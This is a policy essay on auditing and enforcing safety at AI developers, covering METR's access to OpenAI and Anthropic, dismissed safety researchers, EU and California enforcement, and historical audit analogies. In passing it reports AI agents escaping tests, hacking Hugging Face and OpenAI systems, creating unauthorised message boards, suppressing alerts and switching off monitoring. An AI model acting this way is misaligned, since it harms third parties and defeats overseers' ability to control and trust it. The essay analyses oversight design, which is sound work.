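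OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and METR took no other payment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire level 1 audit costs about that much, so audits of large incidents may need much bigger budgets than proposals have assumed. METR could probably pay for its own use of the models in future, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It would still depend partly on OpenAI, which also decided how fast METR could use the models. On the last visit, OpenAI raised that limit to ten times the original.

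OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR could quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and had to paraphrase others. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its substantive findings. The admission is to METR's credit, and it is direct evidence that depending on invitations puts pressure on auditors.

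METR and Redwood worked under tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in another project that began the same month. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued computers never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

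### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using internal figures on training and computing, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration.

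Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was 1.9 times, higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had earlier published from the same kind of test scores, because METR included newer, unreleased models that outsiders could not see.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. It had the right to remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it. METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, given what was at stake, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. For example, METR could publish its conclusion that it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but thezvi,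 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.)

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the danger that METR was studying.

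McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence. It is a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator, which has no model development to speed up, although a regulator can leak too. The evidence also bears on Anthropic's duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues wrote the report, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic promised its own analysis. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders have little basis for disputing either Cotra or Anthropic.

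McCandlish also noted that this project is separate from the October programme and began well before it. Under the October terms, Anthropic may redact only predefined categories, so METR's next report will be a better test of those terms. METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions when it can. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

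### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the company believed the researchers had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that the misconduct went further and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

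The researchers called this a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any company secrets. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers urged it to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was still committed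 to outside evaluators.

Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. A company may legitimately dismiss staff who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to describe what they leaked. But a colleague still at OpenAI knows only that three people who worked with or spoke to outside evaluators lost their jobs. Whichever account is true, the sensible response is to say less to evaluators, because the colleague cannot tell which conversation the company objected to.

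This especially hampers the auditor of a weak organisation. A well-run company records an engineer's worry in an incident log that the auditor can read, but without a log, the auditor can learn of the worry only from the engineer. Some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' messages before the company's incident managers understood what the messages meant. Several researchers also told METR that the models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May, outside the period METR's transcripts covered.

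Auditors are less likely to discover a fault if they can meet only employees whom managers have approved. Suppose 100 people work on a project and five of them know of a fault. An auditor who meets ten of the 100, chosen at random, has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. With 50 meetings, the chance is 97%. Managers who want to hide the fault can reduce the chance to zero by choosing ten people who don't know of it.

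Staff are better at pointing an auditor to a problem than at measuring it. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Californian law may not protect staff who talk to private auditors. SB 53 protects safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority over the problem, but that list does not include private auditors. Lawmakers who want staff to speak to auditors would have to add auditors to it.

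### Minimum terms of access

An outside body that requires an audit should settle the terms itself, because an evaluator who negotiates alone can lose the invitation by asking for too much. *Total research transparency would be nice* objects that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. The following terms go further, and each addresses a failure in the cases above.

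1. The auditor chooses the records and may come back for more. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the agents that had used the message board.
2. The auditor may follow a finding beyond the agreed dates and subject, and the regulator quickly settles any objection. The Hugging Face study had to stop at 13 July, although agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.
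3. The auditor may speak privately with any employee and search internal messages about safety. OpenAI's assessors can do neither, and some of its staff knew things that its incident managers did not.
4. The developer gives staff a written list of what they may not tell the auditor. It gives the regulator written reasons before it disciplines anyone for talking to the auditor. Korbak says he received nothing in writing.
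5. The developer may redact only categories fixed in advance, the auditor may disclose and dispute every redaction, and the regulator receives the full report. Anthropic could withhold most of the key evidence about its acceleration, and in the summer pilot OpenAI could keep the redactions themselves secret.
6. The auditor pays for its own computing and does not rely on the audited developer's models alone to read the records. It could run an open-weight model on the developer's premises, which would also avoid sending transcripts to a rival. METR had to use a model that had taken part in the attack.
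7. The auditor tests repairs before the developer can describe them as complete. METR and Redwood could report only that OpenAI had told them of its fixes.
8. The engagement lasts at least a year, and the auditor reports any refusal of access and counts it against the developer. Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend adverse inferences of this kind when a company refuses without good reason.

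In return for access, auditors should work on the developer's own secure computers and accept liability for leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" sees the most sensitive material and keeps it from everyone else. Such a team could examine a model's architecture, which Anthropic currently withholds even from METR.

A designer who cannot get all eight terms should choose among them based on what records the developer keeps. If the developer has complete logs that its models cannot alter, an auditor who can pick any record will learn a lot without interviewing many people. If the developer has no logs, the right to pick records is of little use, so private interviews and protection for the people interviewed should come first.

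## From an audit finding to a penalty or a repair

An auditor may find that a developer keeps no log of what its models do, but the developer can ignore the finding unless someone with power over it acts. New York City's department declined to investigate fully what the state comptroller's staff had found. In Gujarat, the worst polluters reduced their pollution, probably because their regulator was prepared to cut off their water and electricity. Two studies of corruption in public spending give a clearer idea of what people who might fail an audit fear.

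### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before building began that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%.

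To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Olken's team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what officials reported spending. About 28% of the reported road spending was missing in villages where an audit was unlikely, and 19% where it was certain. Other analyses of the data gave falls of between 5 and 9 percentage points, and the smallest is not statistically significant.

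The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site, since the fall was about the same in villages audited during construction as in those audited only afterwards.

Prosecution was rare, so officials mainly had other consequences to fear. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public. The share of money missing fell most, to about 6%, in villages where the head faced re-election within two years.

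A working court could not have done much with most of the findings. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but usually in the paperwork. Half of the villages kept their expenditure ledgers improperly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt for cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole the cement. Olken thinks this helps explain why about a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The paperwork was still informative, because villages with worse records tended to have more money missing.

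Similarly, if a developer has no log, an auditor can prove that records are missing but not that a model did something dangerous during the gap. A regulator can act on that finding only if the condition makes the missing record itself a breach, as the rewritten condition in an earlier section does.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. In randomly chosen villages, his team sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, in some cases with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell only slightly, a drop that could have been due to chance. The invitations reduced missing wages, since workers had a strong reason to check their own pay, but had no effect on missing materials. Materials made up about three quarters of the spending, and no single villager had much reason to check them. The comment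 forms helped only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government.

The public can probably monitor AI developers in the same limited way. Users may notice when a chatbot harms them, but hardly any could notice that a model had escaped from a test.

As a side effect of the audits, officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, and the auditors did not check for this. Similarly, a developer that expects an audit of its products could do its riskiest work on research models that the audit doesn't cover.

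### Mayors in Brazil

Brazil's federal audit office has chosen municipalities by lottery and examined how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the fact that some municipalities were drawn more than once. Chance alone decided which of them had been audited before, so a later difference between these and the rest is probably an effect of the earlier audit. The sample covers 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL, and 2,241 audits, according to Varella (2020), in *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*.

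Municipalities with an earlier audit had 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to face later legal action. An audit can frighten a mayor because voters or prosecutors may hear of it. Avis and colleagues estimated a model of how mayors weigh these threats and attribute most of the fall in corruption to consequences other than losing an election, such as legal trouble. That attribution depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% comes fairly directly from the lotteries.

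The Indonesian programme needed a reasonably honest audit agency and villagers who could vote against or shame an official, but it hardly used the courts. In Brazil, federal auditors could pass their findings to prosecutors and judges whom the mayors did not control. Neither study shows what an audit achieves when nobody outside the audited body can act on its findings.

The audits in Indonesia also had a larger effect, reducing missing money by roughly 30%. Indonesian officials knew that an audit was coming, while Brazilian mayors knew only that one had happened and another was possible. A regulator might therefore gain more by announcing that it will check every developer's next offline test than by publishing a report on the last one, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

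In both countries the person who took the money risked personal disgrace or prosecution. The AI Act and SB 53 fine the company, so the manager who decides to leave a test unwatched risks much less than an Indonesian village head did.

### How enforcement escalates under the AI Act

Only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no national authority can step in if it hesitates. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice. If these are not enough, the Commission can use a series of formal powers under the Act.

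| Step | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and any other information necessary to judge compliance, by a deadline | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | Information that was too thin to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
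| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | For a systemic risk, an evaluation that gave rise to serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction (Article 93) | Restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to reply |

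Even before a case ends, the Commission can fine a provider solely for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make them legally binding and close the case without a penalty.

These powers are better suited to investigating a dangerous model than a badly run company. An evaluation under Article 92 can show what a model can do, but the failures of summer 2026 were in test environments, alerts and decisions about who could halt a test. Mondaq explains that the AI Office may inspect premises and interview people in cases about certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for the models themselves. The Commission therefore depends mostly on written answers, and a developer without records can provide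 few of them.

Such a developer is still at risk under Article 55's duty to document serious incidents, because an honest reply of "we do not know" may be evidence of a breach.

### The first four months

Sources disagree about when the Commission first used its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about the requests that weekend.

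One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had also stayed out of the informal dialogues, so the Commission was escalating in the order it had announced. Mätzler adds that the AI Office opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

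In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November it asked for more information. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

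The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened any. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

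The proceedings would begin with a dispute over whether the Act's research exemption covers the summer's tests. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could argue that an obligation about development means little if it excludes tests inside the laboratory, while the companies could answer that including those tests would leave the exemption with little effect. A narrower case, about whether the companies properly tracked and fully reported incidents, would partly avoid this question, though they could still dispute whether the duty to track and report covers tests.

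Even a successful case may take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. An order about one model would be out of date by then, so a corrective order would have to concern how the company tests its models.

Staffing limits the pace too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain was also among the groups that urged EU leaders to use the Commission's full range of powers.

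### What American states can impose

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is typical of the new state laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a bill that allowed $10 million and $30 million, but negotiations with the governor reduced the sums. In both states, only the attorney general can bring a case. Illinois cannot penalise a developer for skipping an audit until its audit duty begins in 2028.

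A developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every nine minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. The maximum European fine would equal eleven days of its revenue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 or the conditions Bonta attached to its restructuring in 2025. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose safety committee can, under those conditions,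 halt a release.

There are good reasons for the choice, whatever Bonta's own were. SB 53's incident rule may not have covered the attack, since nobody was hurt. The law's main remedy is also a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, though the profit from an unsafe test will be hard to calculate.

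The older law may also allow larger penalties. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The judge counted about 275,000 violations of this law and a related one, at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. If a court found that OpenAI had misled its customers about safety, the number of violations could be very large, but the state would have to show which statements were misleading and who had been exposed to them.

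Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls while missing or ignoring signs that the models had escaped. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested these allegations.

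Officials in Sacramento and Brussels spent the autumn trying to get information about events whose transcripts METR had read in July and August. They could have started sooner if the law had required that they receive the auditor's full report.

Public nuisance lawsuits have a mixed record of forcing repairs. Californian local governments sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million towards removing it from homes. In 2021 a Californian judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI's own repairs may also help its defence, because Californian courts order a company to change its conduct only if the conduct is likely to continue. However, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

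The disadvantage of using a general law is that developers learn the exact standard only after an accident. A company reading SB 53 in June could see what it had to publish and report, but no statute described how to isolate a hacking test. If Bonta wins, a judge will in effect write the isolation rules for one company.

### Punishing or requiring repair

In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe endangered their states, as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported. The attorneys general did not need to settle which it was in the letter, but the remedy depends on whether the problem is inability or unwillingness.

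Suppose a developer has broken a condition, the repair costs $30 million, and the regulator can fine it $100 million. If the developer pays the fine at once, it can't get the money back by making the repair, so its only reason to spend another $30 million is the fear of a second fine. If the regulator instead suspends the fine for six months and cancels it once an outsider confirms the repair, the developer saves $70 million by repairing.

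The drawback is that every developer would learn that a first breach costs nothing beyond the repair, much as borrowers learned to expect waivers from lenders. The regulator could instead collect $40 million now and suspend $60 million. The developer would still be $30 million better off making the repair, but it would have paid something for the breach.

A suspended fine does little for a developer that cannot make the repair. The developer may spend the $30 million, fail the check and still owe the $60 million. It needs help and more time, and the regulator has to protect the public in the meantime.

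American regulators have tried this with banks. In 2016 Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties for opening millions of accounts without its customers' permission, a small sum for a bank earning more than $20 billion a year. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk controls and independent reviews had confirmed this. Unlike a fine, the limit cost the bank more the longer the improvements took. Even with that pressure and ample money, Wells Fargo needed seven years to get the limit lifted, in June 2025.

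Facebook's case shows how a repair order can fail. In a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company agreed to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook paid, concluded in 2017 that the privacy controls were working. Its assessment covered part of the period in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data on tens of millions of users. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, largely for breaking the earlier order.

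*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives the standard account of how to combine these tools. It describes a pyramid with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. A regulator starts at the bottom and moves up if the company does not cooperate. Companies mostly cooperate early because they know the regulator is able and willing to go higher. Braithwaite later suggested using persuasion for companies that want to comply, deterrence for those that comply when it is in their interest, and removal of the power to do harm for those that are incompetent.

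The following ladder adapts this idea to a frontier developer.

| Step | If the developer is unwilling | If the developer is incapable |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice with a deadline | Keep it short, because delay is what the developer wants | Explain the rule and offer help |
| Formal demand to demonstrate the safeguard | Treat a false or late answer as a separate breach | Use the answer to find out which step is missing |
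| Binding repair plan, checked by an outsider | Attach a suspended fine | Make this the main remedy, with specialists from outside and realistic dates |
| Fine | Set it well above what the developer saved by not complying | Reserve it for hiding the problem, refusing help or leaving funded posts empty |
| Suspension of the risky activity | Impose it if fines fail, until the developer complies | Impose it early if a failure could do severe harm, until the safeguard works |
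| Withdrawal of the model | Use it after repeated breaches | Use it if the model is dangerous in customers' hands and the developer cannot make it safe |

The steps come in this order only for an unwilling developer. With an incapable one, the regulator may have to suspend the dangerous activity near the start and can often skip the fine. The developer with no log could keep selling its current model but stop every test in which a model can run commands until an outsider had checked that the log worked. The suspension need not imply blame. It also gives managers a reason to finish the repair quickly, which helps if the regulator has mistaken an unwilling developer for an incapable one.

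Critics of the enforcement pyramid point out that escalating one step at a time is unsafe when a single failure could be a disaster, and that regulators often lack the staff to follow up. Both objections apply to AI. A partial answer is to set time limits in advance, so that the next step follows automatically unless an official publishes reasons for stopping. The regulator then doesn't need to make a new political decision at every stage, though officials under enough pressure can still stop the process by publishing poor reasons.

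OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their controls before any regulator took a formal step. The most useful step for an official now is probably to require the companies to show, on a few recent tests chosen at random, that the new controls work, since METR and Redwood had to take OpenAI's word for its repairs. A fine would make much more sense for OpenAI's decision to run a hacking test without the monitoring it used on its products than for the incidents Anthropic found by searching its own records, because fining those would discourage other companies from looking.

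### Pressure on the enforcers

An outside body that can escalate its penalties may still decide not to because of political pressure. Washington has been pressing the EU over its technology laws for more than a year, and President Trump has repeatedly threatened trade measures against countries whose digital rules he regards as aimed at American companies. After the EU fined X in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Like the Indonesian and Brazilian audits, the entry bans had consequences for individuals, but these were people on the side of enforcement.

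The Commission replied at the time that it would defend its right to set its own rules, and went ahead with its AI requests in 2026. Virkkunen has promised "all necessary steps" to make AI companies comply. According to ECO, she also points out that several American states are investigating the same incidents. This is one of the EU's better replies, because a case against OpenAI is harder to present as an attack on American business when California's attorney general alleges much the same facts.

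The Commission also hopes that American politics will change. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI agreement since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. But the president conducts trade policy and will be in office until January 2029.

Ordering a company to show that a safeguard works might provoke less anger than a billion-dollar fine, because the EU would collect no money and a careful company would spend little to comply. The order would not satisfy an administration that objects to the laws themselves. Sending the same request to European and Chinese developers at the same time would at least weaken the charge of discrimination.

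California has a financial reason to be cautious about suing AI developers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, he had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint that he has singled it out. Asking every large developer in the state for the same records would answer it more fully.

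The federal government may also try to remove the states' powers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious targets. The Unfair Competition Law is decades old and applies to every kind of business, so a challenge to AI laws would probably not end Bonta's case.

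## Supplying the missing institution from outside

A regulator that suspends a developer's riskiest tests until the developer keeps a log may wait a long time if nobody at the developer can build one. The remaining option is for an outsider to do the work. Governments have let foreigners do this kind of work for more than a century, often under pressure, and have given them four different degrees of control.

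| Degree | Who decides | Example | For the developer with no log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Local managers, after hearing the outsider | An American customs official in Ecuador after 1929 | Outside engineers design a logging system, and managers choose whether to install it |
| Co-signing | Both, since either can refuse | Foreign experts in Liberia's ministries | A risky test starts only when a manager and an outside specialist both approve it |
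| Running a function | The outsider, within one job | American customs collectors in Nicaragua | An outside team keeps the log, reads it and halts runs |
| Replacing the authority | The outsider, on nearly everything | The American governor of Cuba, 1906 to 1909 | A receiver appointed by a court takes over from the chief executive |

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic fall below the first row, because they observe and report but have no part in decisions.

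### American customs collectors

In the first three decades of the twentieth century, American officials took charge of customs, and sometimes of other taxes, in eight Latin American countries. Duties on trade supplied more than half of government revenue in the region. The U.S. government believed that local collectors stole much of the duties, and it expected Americans, who owed nothing to local politicians, to collect more. The legal basis was often a loan contract. Gulati, reviewing a history by the economist Noel Maurer, describes bonds under which American-approved receivers would take over the tax system if the borrower stopped paying.

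Arroyo and Maurer (2013), in *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities*, compared revenue in these countries with revenue elsewhere in the region between 1899 and 1931, allowing for the First World War and changes in trade prices, and found that revenue was lower under the Americans. Because falling revenue might have brought the Americans in, Arroyo and Maurer also used factors that made a receivership more likely for other reasons, such as a short sailing distance from New York, and found the same result.

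The size of the effect is hard to believe. Even one of the more cautious estimates implies that customs revenue fell by about two thirds, and the histories of the individual countries show no drop that large. Distance from New York may also affect revenue for reasons unrelated to receiverships. It is safer to conclude that foreign control generally failed to raise revenue.

The first receivership, in the Dominican Republic, was the exception. Under an agreement of 1905, Americans ran the customs service, sent up to 55% of the revenue to creditors and gave the rest to the government. Revenue rose, largely because rebels stopped raiding the customhouses once American officials worked in them and gunboats patrolled offshore. But the rebels found money elsewhere, civil war resumed in 1912, and the United States occupied the country in 1916.

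Peru's president invited the Americans in, and in 1921 he gave William Cumberland, an economist from the University of Minnesota, broad authority over customs. Officials whom Cumberland dismissed stayed at their desks and lived on bribes instead of salaries, and one challenged him to a duel. Before he left in 1924, he also found that members of congress were taking a quarter of schoolteachers' pay, and they offered him a share.

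In Panama, the president bypassed the American fiscal agent with a law that let the treasury pay ministers' drafts directly. A later agent let the government spend as it liked, including on new cars for the president, the cabinet and the agent himself. In Bolivia, revenue rose, but at least two thirds of the early increase came from higher taxes and the reorganisation of one mining company. Audits of companies brought in only 2.4% of what the foreign-run commission collected.

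Arroyo and Maurer think that the foreigners disrupted the informal arrangements these offices had relied on without putting anything effective in their place. Giving the foreigners more power did not solve this. The American governor of Cuba controlled the whole government and still handed out jobs to rival politicians, because refusing them risked another revolt.

Governments could also end a receivership fairly easily, because Washington was not prepared to send marines to restore one. Ecuador's new constitution of 1929 stripped its American customs director of his authority, though he stayed on as an adviser.

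Honduras used a simpler method in 1926. To secure a loan, it put a 3% tax on exports, and exporters paid by buying stamps that only the National City Bank of New York sold. The United States agreed not to admit Honduran goods without the stamps. No foreigner had to manage Honduran customs officers, and corrupt officers could not sell the stamps.

### Two signatures in Liberia

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, and the transitional government that followed was so corrupt that donors threatened to withhold aid. In September 2005 it accepted the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program. The program placed foreign experts in the finance ministry, the central bank, the port, the airport, the state petroleum company and other bodies. Many had co-signing authority, so a large payment needed the approval of both a Liberian manager and a foreign adviser.

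A second signature helps only if the second signer judges independently. Suppose a local manager approves 30% of improper payments and a foreign expert who must also sign would approve 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of improper payments get through. If the expert trusts the manager's judgment, 30% still do. Independent review also delays more proper payments. If each signer wrongly refuses 5% of them, nearly 10% are held up.

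Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who became president in January 2006, kept the programme her predecessors had agreed to. By April 2008 her government's finances had improved appreciably, according to USIP's *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program a "Necessary Intrusion?"*. Peace and a more competent president would have improved them anyway, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the second signatures.

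*Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) assesses the part of the programme that USAID paid for. International Development Group, which carried out the evaluation, says the programme worked because it made corruption harder, though it did not eliminate it. But the firm adds that the indicators mostly tracked outputs instead of impact, which leaves little evidence for judging that claim.

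The American part ended in 2010, the year Liberia won $4.6 billion in debt relief. Until then, the prospect of that relief had given the government a strong reason to tolerate the foreigners. A five-year, $45 million successor concentrated on training Liberian institutions, according to the Addis Tax Initiative's *Governance and Economic Management Support (GEMS)*. The foreigners had moved from co-signing towards advising.

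### Prosecutors in Guatemala

Guatemala's courts seldom convicted powerful people, partly because criminal networks had allies in the police and the prosecution service. In 2004 the country's Constitutional Court objected to a plan for a United Nations commission that could bring prosecutions on its own. Foreign donors funded the version that began work in 2007, the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG, from its Spanish name). It could investigate and join a case alongside the national prosecutor, but Guatemalan prosecutors had to bring the charges and Guatemalan judges decided the cases.

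The commission therefore depended on the attorney general, and for several years the holders of that office were willing to work with it. In 2015 it helped expose a network of officials who took bribes from importers in return for lower customs duties, much the same fraud that American collectors had failed to stop elsewhere a century earlier. The vice-president and then the president, Otto Pérez Molina, resigned, and in 2022 a Guatemalan court convicted both. Over its twelve years the commission's cases led to about 400 convictions.

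The president decided every two years whether to renew the commission's mandate. In 2017 the commission and the attorney general tried to have President Jimmy Morales's immunity lifted so that they could investigate his campaign finances. He ordered the commissioner to leave the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the order. In 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate and barred the commissioner from returning. The commission closed in September 2019. Polls had shown that most Guatemalans trusted it, but that gave it no legal protection.

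### Factory inspectors in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before. The state had too few inspectors to check thousands of factories. Private auditors had visited some of the factories in the building but had not examined its structure.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which followed within weeks, was a five-year contract between clothing companies and trade unions. More than 200 companies eventually signed. They paid for independent engineers to inspect over 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards and publish the results. Each factory got a repair plan with deadlines. If a factory refused to carry out its plan, every signatory company had to stop buying from it. The companies also had to agree terms that let their suppliers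 afford the work.

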